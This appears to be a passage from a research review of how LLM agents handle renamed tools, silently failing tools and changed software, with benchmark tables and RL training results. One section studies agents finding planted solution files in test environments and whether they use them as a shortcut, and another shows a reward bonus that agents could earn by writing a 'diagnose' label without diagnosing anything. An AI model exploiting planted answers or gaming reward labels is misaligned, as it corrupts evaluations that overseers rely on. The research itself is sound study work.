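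Gu and colleagues also counted how often models called commands by their old names across the AgentGym environments. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B made about 13 such calls per task when the new names were synonyms and 14 when they were symbols, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B made about 4 and 7. Before fine-tuning, both models made 0.15 or fewer per task.

The SQL environment is an exception. PIPE changes the label `sql`, which models often put at the start of a block of database code. In the synonym version, Gemma 3 4B used the old label about seven times per task before any fine-tuning, and GPT-4o-mini used it about once. The habit plausibly comes from ordinary training text, which contains many blocks with this label. In that respect, the habit is more like a memorized fix than a word learned from agent recordings is.

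In a third case, an agent used the new action name correctly but still failed. It had to find the total number of medals won by the United States in a database table, but it submitted the column heading "Total" as its answer without running a query. It then invented two more questions from the user and answered those with column headings too. Counting calls to the old name would not detect this kind of failure.

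### Interface Reliance

To measure agents' preference for old names directly, Gu and colleagues let them use either the original name or a synonym for each action, and the instructions listed both as valid. Agents might favor whichever name came first, so the researchers counterbalanced the order by having each agent do the tasks twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first.

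For each task k, n_ori is the number of calls by the original name and n_syn the number by the synonym. Over K tasks, Interface Reliance is

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (n_ori + α) / (n_syn + α) ] )

The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher ratio means a preference for the original names.

Suppose an agent uses the synonym once in one task and the original name 20 times in another. The ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the longer task. IR instead uses the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21) ≈ 3.2. Gu and colleagues chose it because agents tend to stick with the first name they use, so a few long tasks could otherwise dominate the result.

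The highest IR with α at 1 was 15.5, for AgentLM-14b (listed as 13b in these results) in AgentBench's ALFWorld. An agent that makes n calls, all by the old name, gets a ratio of n + 1 at that setting, so its IR depends on how long the tasks are. The 15.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model used the old names 15.5 times as often as the new ones. Its IR was 29.8 with α at 0.5 and 8.3 with α at 2, and all three values fit an agent that made about 14 or 15 calls per task and hardly ever used the new names.

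In OperatingSystem, AgentLM-70b had an IR of 3.9 and the smaller AgentLM model had an IR of 1.4. GPT-3.5, which did not have the training, scored 2.7, perhaps because `bash` is such a common label in ordinary text.

IR did not predict the collapse on WebShop, where the same two AgentLM models had values of 0.93 and 1.00. An agent with no preference would score about 1, but so would an agent that always used the name listed first or made no valid calls. A model may also use either name when both work and still fail when one is removed, so a low IR is not enough to conclude that a model can cope with renaming.

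### Changes during training

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data behind AgentLM and tested it after each pass. Early in training, the score on AgentBench's database tasks rose with the original names, while the scores with new names fell and IR rose. With more training, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly.

A developer who tracked only the original score would have seen early improvement and could have stopped training when the model was most dependent on the old names. Further training does not always remove this dependence. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B both did much worse with new names throughout the eight epochs.

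In OperatingSystem the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly when the new names were symbols. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that attachment is harder to overcome when names have no meaning. That explanation doesn't fit well, because symbols have no meaning and the model recovered mainly with them.

### Models without this training

The February 2026 preprint of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* describes models without trajectory fine-tuning as "largely stable" when names change. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls them only "often more stable". Other results support the more cautious wording.

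*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of 15 tools with `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept their descriptions. Qwen 3 4B still chose the right tool every time, but the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), uninformative function names caused a slight drop on one set of tasks and severe failures on two others. *RoTBench* (2024) found that altered tool names lowered models' performance more than altered parameter names did, while people's performance stayed relatively stable.

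Familiar names can also mislead a model that has had no agent training of this kind. Tajdini and colleagues offered models a cheaper or faster equivalent of the usual tool under a new name and asked for the better option. Qwen2.5-3B got 24.2% of these calls right with the original names and 41.9% when neutral identifiers replaced them. For the newer Qwen3.5-4B, replacing the names made little difference (83.1% and 81.0%).

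### What renaming leaves untouched

Renaming a command never makes a correct belief about its behavior false. Suppose `systemctl` were called `zq` on the Ubuntu 24.04 machine where restarting SSH fails to change its port. An agent with a memorized fix would run `zq restart ssh` and fail, as it would under the old name. On an older system, the same agent would succeed under either name. Comparing results under the old and new names therefore doesn't test whether the agent knows how SSH gets its port, and a model that copes well with new names may still rely on memorized fixes.

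Lv and colleagues came closer to testing this by keeping a tool's familiar name and changing its description to forbid its use. This change lowered their Qwen model's accuracy by 29.8 points before any tool training, by 67.7 points after 200 steps of training on demonstrations, and by 50.4 points after 800 steps. In another test, they changed a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and its description stated the new number. Models trained on demonstrations still tended to use 0.5.

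Tajdini and colleagues also tried giving each WebShop action a name that suggested the other, much like swapping `len` and `print` in Python. AgentLM-7B scored zero. A version they had trained to handle new names also scored zero, although it scored 76.0 when the new names were synonyms.

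## Do agents notice that a familiar fix has stopped working, and when do they give it up?

An agent may be right to repeat a familiar fix that has failed once. Downloads time out and services start slowly, so a single failure can come from a temporary problem. Before calling an agent stubborn, researchers need a standard for how many failures should lead it to try something else.

### How many failures should it take?

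Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they could calculate the answer. A locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and the agent has a key and a hammer. Normally, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt gets the same reply, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the reply whether the key jammed or the lock changed.

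Suppose the lock has changed in a share ν of games. In those games, k failures in a row are certain. In the rest, the chance of k failures is 0.2^k. The two ways of seeing k failures therefore have probabilities ν and (1 − ν) × 0.2^k. Dividing the first by their sum gives the probability that the lock has changed:

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν = 0.05, one failure raises the probability of a changed lock from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. A second failure raises it to 57% and a third to 87%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five, because the key always fails in a changed lock but only one time in five in an unchanged one.

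If the agent has one attempt left, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice when π is greater than 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. With ν = 0.05, the agent should therefore try the key twice and then switch. If it has two attempts left, it can try each tool once, and the order doesn't affect its chance of getting out.

How long an agent should keep trying the key depends on how common changes are. If the lock has changed in 30% of games, one failure raises the probability that it has changed in this game to 68%, and the agent should switch at once. If the lock has changed in only one game in a thousand, that probability is still 38% after four failures, and a fifth attempt with the key is reasonable.

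When an agent should give up a fix also depends on how often the fix fails by chance. A restarted service almost always reads its configuration. Suppose it failed to do so 1% of the time, instead of the key's 20%. An agent that saw a 5% chance that restarting no longer works should then raise that to 84% after one failure. If it restarts SSH on Ubuntu 24.04 and still finds it on port 22, it has little reason to restart it again.

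An agent at a real terminal has neither of these numbers, but it can investigate, which the game doesn't allow. A single command, such as one that lists the open ports, may provide more information than several retries. The formula is therefore most useful for identifying clear cases of persisting too long.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, played by a script that switched tools with probability π(k). The models learned almost the same switching pattern. For rules that change 5% of the time, they gave the alternative tool a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. They responded less to failures when they had seen the rule in only 900 games than when they had seen it more often, so more exposure to a rule did not make them persist with it longer.

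Preliminary results for OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, were different. The researchers told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time when it only weakly associated the tool with the obstacle, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. The result is tentative because part of this difference existed before any failure and the model won only 60% of normal games.

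The two results may be compatible. In the artificial games, every rule came with examples of what to do when the tool failed. Ordinary text probably has far more examples of keys opening locks than of people giving up on a key, and a memorized fix may persist for the same reason. (Further training by reinforcement learning can change when the small models switch, a subject for the next section.)

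### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) measured how agents respond when a tool they have been using stops working. The idea comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards by a rule and then change the rule without warning.

In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 requests in one session, such as finding a time for a 75-minute meeting and drafting an email about it. It has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. The tools take the same inputs and return the same kind of output, but have different names and descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other groups return only a failure message.

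Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then splits the session into three copies. In the first, A works again. In the second, C works for the first time. In the third, B keeps working, as a control that shows how the agent would have acted without a change. After another 25 turns, Ye splits each copy into three again, which gives nine possible endings.

Four models went through this procedure 16 times each. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working lookup tool and the supporting tools it needed, without doing anything forbidden, such as sending the email. The first three columns give the percentage of turns completed after the first split. The last column gives the percentage of periods between shifts in which the agent followed what Ye calls a single routine, meaning it called the same combination of groups on every turn that involved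 a lookup.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Single routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 | 66 |

The last column shows that three of the models often settled into a single routine, while GPT-5.5 rarely did. It is not a count of errors, because keeping to one routine is sensible while the tools stay the same.

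All four models did worst when C began to work. Habit may not be the only reason, since an agent that had tried C in the first 40 turns had seen it fail and had some grounds for avoiding it. But working tools in this test never fail by chance, and once A and B had both failed, C was the only group left to try. Even allowing for bad luck, continuing with A and B for 25 turns is hard to justify.

GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the turns after the change to C, but only 25% of its lookup calls went to group C. In about half of the turns, it called tools from all three groups, including those that didn't work. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller experiment with six runs, completing 99% of these turns. An agent that routinely tries every group can complete a turn without concluding that anything has changed.

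Some of the other agents saw the failures but misread them. In one session, MiMo-V2.5 called eight lookup tools from groups A and B after the change to C. All eight failed, and it concluded that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email saying so. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it treated the zeros from its searches of the UTF-16 logs as a count of errors.

In another session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on A from the start and ignored both changes. At turn 41, its reasoning included the words "All failed", but it then took a meeting time from a time-zone comparison tool and drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. The agent had produced a draft and was never told that the turn had counted as incomplete, so it may have seen no problem to solve.

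Because an agent can only keep to a habit it has formed, Ye checked which agents had settled on B before C replaced it. An agent counted as settled if at least 80% of its recent lookup calls went to B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. When these agents later failed to call C, they nearly always favored B. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only 2 runs, so most of its failures came from never finding a reliable group.

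An agent that keeps using an old tool can look adaptable when that tool starts working again. In a shorter test with a different harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used no working lookup tool in 72% of turns when B was the right group and 75% when C was. When A began to work again, 89% of its lookup calls went to the right group, because it had mostly been using A all along.

Ye also tried a clearer error message, which said that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This hardly changed how well GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro adapted, although each model had only four or five runs with the new message. The word "temporarily" may have encouraged the models to retry the tool, since it suggests that the tool could work next time.

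### Telling the agent when to switch

Adding a short instruction to the prompt helped two of the models a great deal. The agent was to keep using the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to another group of tools as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

Ye scored each agent by taking the share of its lookup calls that went to the working group in each period after a shift and multiplying the shares. For example, an agent that sends half of its calls to the working group in each of three periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The table also gives the percentage of turns with no call to C when C was the only group that worked.

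| Model | Score, usual prompt | Score, added instructions | No call to C, usual prompt | No call to C, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61 | 52 |

GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates how much better it became at the job, because the score penalizes extra calls and the new instructions told the agent not to make them. GPT-5.5 had already been completing most turns by calling several groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement is better evidence that the instructions helped with the job itself. Without them, it ignored C in over a third of the turns when only C worked, and with them it never ignored C in those turns.

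The instructions also give the agent the rule it would otherwise have to work out. The results therefore show that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can give up a failed tool when told to, but not that they would decide to do so themselves. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could not reliably follow the rule even when given it.

GPT-5.5's habit of trying everything also depended partly on how the tools were described. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were presented as competing providers.

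### Why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were more likely to write a failed command again once the harness had added the command and its error message to the transcript.

In one environment, the models used twelve simulated office tools for tasks such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event. Gumaan took a correct call and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. The study then measured the probability that the model would write this faulty call before and after the call and its error message appeared in the transcript:

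corrective gain = log P(call before) − log P(call after)

The gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the failure made each model more likely to repeat the call. On average, the probability of the failed call among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models always wrote their most probable next token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), they would have written that exact call in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. SmolLM2-135M would have repeated it in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never have done so.

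To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. Having the text of the call in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mainly copying it. In a second environment, where the models repaired Python programs, the error messages pushed them slightly away from the faulty program, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

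The models were very unlikely to write the faulty calls before seeing them, so the repetition cannot have come from a memorized fix. This is a reason to read an agent's trajectory carefully, since an agent that repeats `systemctl restart ssh` may have learned that remedy in training or may be copying the line above.

If the text of the failed call is the problem, the harness can remove it. Gumaan replaced the call with a short description, for example that an attempt to create an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument, and this removed 76% of the effect. Another approach is to block the model from writing the exact string again. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not help.

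Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repeats of it 2.6 times as common. Deletion puts the model back in the situation where it made the mistake, and a model that always chooses its most probable response will make the same mistake again.

Larger agents may behave differently, because in both environments the effect was smaller in bigger models within a family. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the figure. The study therefore can't explain why much larger models, such as Grok-4.20, often repeated failed methods in AGNI's environments.

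### Checking whether the old rule still holds

Repeating an earlier action can also be a good way to detect a change. In AdaExploreBench, where a hidden rule changes partway through an invented job, an agent can rerun a trial case from before the change and see whether the result differs.

Wang and colleagues counted how often agents repeated old cases. They also asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and at the end of the run, and scored how well the two descriptions captured what had changed. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old case per run and scored 10%. GPT-6 Sol repeated 7 and scored 48%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 10 and scored 64%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most, 16, but scored 45%.

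For the models that could recognize changes reasonably well, runs with more repeated cases tended to have better descriptions of the change. Rechecking may help an agent notice a change, but an agent that already suspects one has more reason to recheck.

Requiring more trials did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues set a minimum number, the agents tried an average of 54 different cases, up from 34, and rechecked more old ones, but their accuracy fell by an average of 2 points. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points when the agents could keep looking at the cases they had already been scored on. Qwen3.8-27B was an exception and got worse, perhaps because it kept relying on cases from before the change.

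Wang and colleagues compared agents' descriptions of the rule before and after it changed. The description stayed the same in 36.3% of the runs they examined, and in 65.6% of those with GPT-6 Luna. Some of these agents may never have learned the part of the rule that changed, and so had no correct belief to give up.

The same problem affects the finding that agents missed reversed factors more often than replaced ones. All eight models showed this pattern, which fits the idea that revising what a familiar thing does is harder than learning that something new matters. But an agent can identify a replacement just by knowing which factors count, while to identify a reversal it has to get the factor's direction right both before and after the change. Reversals may therefore be harder to detect even for an agent with no bias toward the old rule.

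### Solutions that agents see and leave alone

A failed command gives an agent a reason to look for another approach. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* tests whether agents pick up useful information when nothing has gone wrong. The researchers placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing test sets. In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, each solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help text said that an extra command "returns the complete solution to this task".

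The researchers counted a solution as seen when its name or description appeared in a command's output, and as used when the agent later ran any command that mentioned it, even just to open the file. On Terminal-Bench, the three main models saw the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. On SWE-bench Verified, they saw it in 53–98% and used it in 6–17%. On AppWorld, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs and used the command in 0.53%.

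The usage percentages are shares of all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the solution. In the Terminal-Bench runs where it saw the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time. The other two models, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on terminal tasks, used it about 63% of the time. The paper's claim that agents usually ignore the solutions they find is therefore too strong for those two models on Terminal-Bench, although it holds on the other test sets.

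Several conditions affected how often agents used what they saw:

- **Reasoning effort.** Among Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used it in 18% at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, its use stayed near zero at every setting.
- **Tools.** When gpt-oss-120b got a dedicated file editor as well as a shell, its use of solutions on SWE-bench Verified fell from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another.
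- **Prompting.** With the basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to investigate every file it discovered raised this to 37%.

The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor tends to start editing immediately instead of examining its surroundings. It may also have less need for someone else's answer because it can solve more tasks itself. In the second harness, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original tasks with the editor and only 5.8% without it.

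The prompt for the main Terminal-Bench results included an instruction to investigate every file. Even so, gpt-oss-120b left the solution file unopened more than half the time after it appeared in a directory listing. The same instruction also gave the best score on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

To study the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Command A Reasoning on successful trajectories from gpt-oss-120b, one on varied terminal tasks and the other on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained version completed more single attempts than the terminal-trained version (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Over ten attempts at each task, it used the solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the terminal-trained version.

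This suggests that practice on a narrow set of tasks can teach an agent a reliable procedure but make it less responsive to anything outside that procedure. The evidence from Terminal-Bench is weaker. The AppWorld version used solutions in fewer runs there than the terminal version (40.8% compared with 50.3%), but it also saw them less often. Once they had seen a solution, both versions used it about 62–63% of the time.

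Training on similar tasks did not always make agents use solutions less often. A third version, trained on software bugs, used solutions in 21.5% of SWE-bench Verified runs, compared with 14.8% for the terminal version. The researchers also tried to train agents directly to pay attention to unexpected information, for example by removing files partway through a task and putting them back. None of their three methods increased the use of solutions.

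### Were the agents avoiding cheating?

Developers try to discourage models from exploiting tests, and an agent might leave `solution.sh` alone because using a file that contains the answer looks like cheating. If that is why agents ignored the solutions, the study measured their reluctance to cheat rather than whether they notice useful information.

The researchers also checked whether agents left the solution unused because they suspected a trap. Each time an agent saw the solution but did not use it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that followed into one of five categories. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of these runs, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. On SWE-bench Verified, it never mentioned the solution in 96.8% of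 these runs.

None of the five categories covered agents that left the file unused because they considered it cheating. An agent that called using the file unfair would probably have been counted under "prefers its own approach", which covered 4.9% of gpt-oss-120b's unused solutions on Terminal-Bench, or among those that mentioned the file and moved on. When an agent said nothing about the file, its reason is also unclear, because a model may have learned to skip such files without explaining why.

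Changing the file name provides better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in `README.md`, a file name that programmers routinely open and that doesn't suggest an answer is inside. gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it used `solution.sh`. If the model had avoided `solution.sh` because using it seemed like cheating, it should have opened the README more often. A README also seems less likely to help, which could have cancelled out that effect, but inattention is a simpler explanation.

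gpt-oss-120b also used `solution.sh` more often when, on first coming across the file, it received a message asking whether any of its observations could be relevant to the task. Its use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't mention the file or give permission to use it, although an agent might have taken it as a hint. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs.

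The objection is harder to dismiss for AppWorld, where the researchers did not try a more neutral name for the command and the prompt did not tell agents to investigate everything they found. A command that returns the solution is also plainly out of place beside apps for email and music. The 0.53% could therefore reflect some reluctance as well as inattention.

AGNI's tasks avoid this difficulty because an agent has good reason to read ordinary settings and error messages, but agents sometimes missed the change there too.

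## Can training make agents adapt to changed software?

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues could not train agents to make more use of unexpected information, but Singh and colleagues had better results by training agents in altered environments and rewarding them only for completing the task.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters), mainly with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. Each model attempts each task 16 times, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the test script and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

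### Ordinary training and altered training

The first experiments used 8,000 ordinary tasks from Endless Terminals. Some of them used ECHO, a method that also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. AGNI then made altered versions of 4,000 of the tasks, and Singh and colleagues built two mixes of 8,000 tasks each. The unpaired mix combines 4,000 ordinary tasks with altered versions of 4,000 different ones, while the paired mix has both versions of the same 4,000 tasks.

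The table gives Qwen3-8B's pass@1 on the 140 pairs of Endless Terminals test tasks, none of which appeared in training. The last column is the altered score divided by the original score.

| Training | Original | Altered | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
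| GRPO, unpaired mix | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired mix | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training with GRPO raised the model's scores in both the original and altered environments, but widened the gap between them by more than 16 points. The altered score was still a fifth of the original score, so the model had become better at the tasks without becoming better or worse at coping with changes. ECHO nearly doubled that fraction, although the model never saw an altered environment in training. This may be because a model that has practised predicting output is quicker to notice when the output is odd.

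When training included altered tasks, GRPO raised the score on altered tasks to about two and a half times what ordinary training achieved. The score on original tasks barely changed, so the altered tasks did more than provide harder practice. The paired mix did slightly better than the unpaired one, and Singh and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions of a task may help a model learn when a change calls for a different strategy. But the difference on altered tasks is only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

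The larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern. It scored 24.6% on altered tasks after ordinary training and 35.5% after training on the paired mix. Its score on the original tasks also rose, from 65.3% to 67.1%.

The improvement also carried over to TB-Lite, which supplied no training tasks. Qwen3-8B's score on the altered tasks rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to 4.1% with the unpaired mix and 5.0% with the paired one. Qwen3-14B's rose from 2.9% to 5.5%. Both models still failed about 19 of every 20 attempts at these tasks, so the result shows only that some of the training transferred.

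### Stating the purpose of each action

Once they noticed a problem, the stronger models in AGNI's main evaluation were better at diagnosing it and making a new plan. Singh and colleagues tried to encourage this by making the agent label every command with one of five purposes: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. The new prompt also explains when to use each label.

They first used this prompt only at test time, with the model they had trained on the paired mix. They then trained a new model on the same mix with the prompt present throughout. Three more models also received small bonuses for certain patterns of labels and commands.

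| Qwen3-8B, paired mix | Original | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Purposes stated at test only | 61.3 | 32.6 | 28.7 |
| Purposes stated in training too | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |
| With bonus for recovery and checking | 69.6 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| With bonus for exploring after a diagnosis | 53.9 | 25.1 | 28.8 |
| With bonus for exploring, checking and finishing | 67.0 | 38.8 | 28.2 |

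Training with the labels raised the score by 8.4 points on the altered software and by 4.5 points on the original. Some of this gain could have come from the advice about when to inspect or diagnose, even without the labels. All these runs used the paired mix, so they don't show whether labels would help a model trained only on ordinary tasks.

The bonuses changed what the agents did much more than how often they succeeded. For example, one bonus gave 0.1 when a command that had failed later worked, if the agent had labelled a step "diagnose" or "revise" in between. It gave another 0.1 for a read-only check, labelled "verify", after the last change to the system. The share of attempts with such a check rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but the altered score rose by only 0.1 points. The original score rose by about 5 points, so the habit was of some use on ordinary tasks.

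The second bonus lowered the altered score by almost 13 points. It rewarded agents for trying new fixes after a failure, as long as they had first labelled a step "diagnose" or "revise". Agents used one of those labels soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%. The bonus depended on the label and the pattern of commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right, so an agent could earn it by writing "diagnose" and trying something new.

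### What the model has to see succeed

In GRPO, a model learns only from differences within a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions, is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − r̄

If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If all four fail, every advantage is 0, and if all four succeed, every advantage is also 0. Either way, the group teaches the model nothing. (Singh and colleagues' version also adjusts for the spread of rewards within a group, but groups with identical rewards are just as useless.)

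Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied how this affects switching tools. They further trained the small models that had learned the key-and-hammer game from scripted play, using GRPO and rewarding them for winning.

When the models had seen enough switching in the scripted games, the reward moved them towards the better choice, whether that was the key or the hammer, even though the key wins most games. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when trying the key again is better, and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures, when the hammer is better.

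The researchers then made timely switching rare in the scripted games by replacing some of them with games played by a character who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times, which is too late to help. Across seven levels of rarity, the share of decisions after two failures that used the hammer ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

When models initially tried the hammer in 1 of 23 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch from the key to the hammer with groups of 4 attempts, and 9 of 10 did with groups of 16. When models initially tried it in 1 of 232 attempts or less often, none of 90 runs learned to switch with the same budget of 102,400 attempts. Training instead reduced these models' probability of trying the hammer by between a quarter and a half. They rarely tried it, so training included few successes with it, while the key kept working on unchanged locks.

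In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools either for none of the nine obstacles tested (138 runs) or for all of them (53 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch for only some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

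### Counting the groups that can teach

The researchers could predict which runs would learn by estimating how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won. If a single attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. The agent had a 10% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

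This explains why large groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose q is 2% on changed locks, and 5% of locks have changed. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 gives 25,600 groups, of which about 1,280 face a changed lock. Each of those has a 7.8% chance of containing a winning switch, so about 99 should succeed. Groups of 64 have a 73% chance each, but there are only 1,600 of them and about 80 face a changed lock, so about 58 should succeed. With groups of 256, only about 20 face a changed lock, so the total is very unlikely to reach 35. In the experiment, 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch.

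Repeating problems helps because each repeat gives the model a new group. In the runs with groups of 256, the model learned to switch in all 10 when it was shown each of the run's 400 problems eight times.

A larger budget also helped where no run had succeeded before. When the switch had a rate of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times the budget, almost exactly the number expected from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that a 50% chance of success would take about 40 times the original budget. Splitting one long run into eight shorter ones, each starting from the untrained model, cut successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

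The count held up when the researchers changed the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings, although the number of groups needed sometimes doubled or tripled. However, these experiments all took place in a toy world with a language of only 108 tokens, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, about a hundredth of Qwen3-8B's size. All 39 rules followed the same pattern, with two tools per obstacle, so trying the other tool was always a complete plan. This may be why the models learned to switch everywhere at once. An agent whose SSH restart has failed has no ready alternative and has to find out what else might work.

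We can therefore infer little about terminal agents from the figure of 35, but they also need some successes to learn from. Before training, Qwen3-8B passed 7.1% of its attempts at altered test tasks. If every altered training task had that success rate, about 69% of groups of 16 attempts would include a pass. The real share was probably lower, since passes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, but the model did have some successes to learn from. Adding more altered tasks would not help with changes it never gets past. Disclosing the change in some training attempts might produce successes on those tasks, since disclosure raised the scores of all the models AGNI tested.

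### Training on the test's own kinds of change

Singh and colleagues kept their test tasks out of training, but the same pipeline produced both sets, with GPT-5.5 designing changes along the same four dimensions. An agent could therefore improve by learning which changes AGNI tends to make. After thousands of altered tasks, it might routinely list the environment variables, run `type -a` on any command that fails, and read the global configuration files. These are sensible habits, many of them shared by human administrators, but an agent that finds TAR_OPTIONS because it always lists the environment variables has not shown that it can trace an unfamiliar fault. The models that Gu and colleagues tested learned action names from recorded attempts, and an agent could similarly learn the patterns in a generator's tasks.

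Lv and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such training can be specific. They added three kinds of disturbance, first separately and then together, to the demonstrations from which a Qwen model learned to use tools. The first three results in the table are changes in accuracy, in points, compared with undisturbed tasks. The last is the percentage of impossible tasks the agent correctly refused.

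| Disturbance added in training | Familiar tool forbidden | Reply redirects to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Impossible task refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

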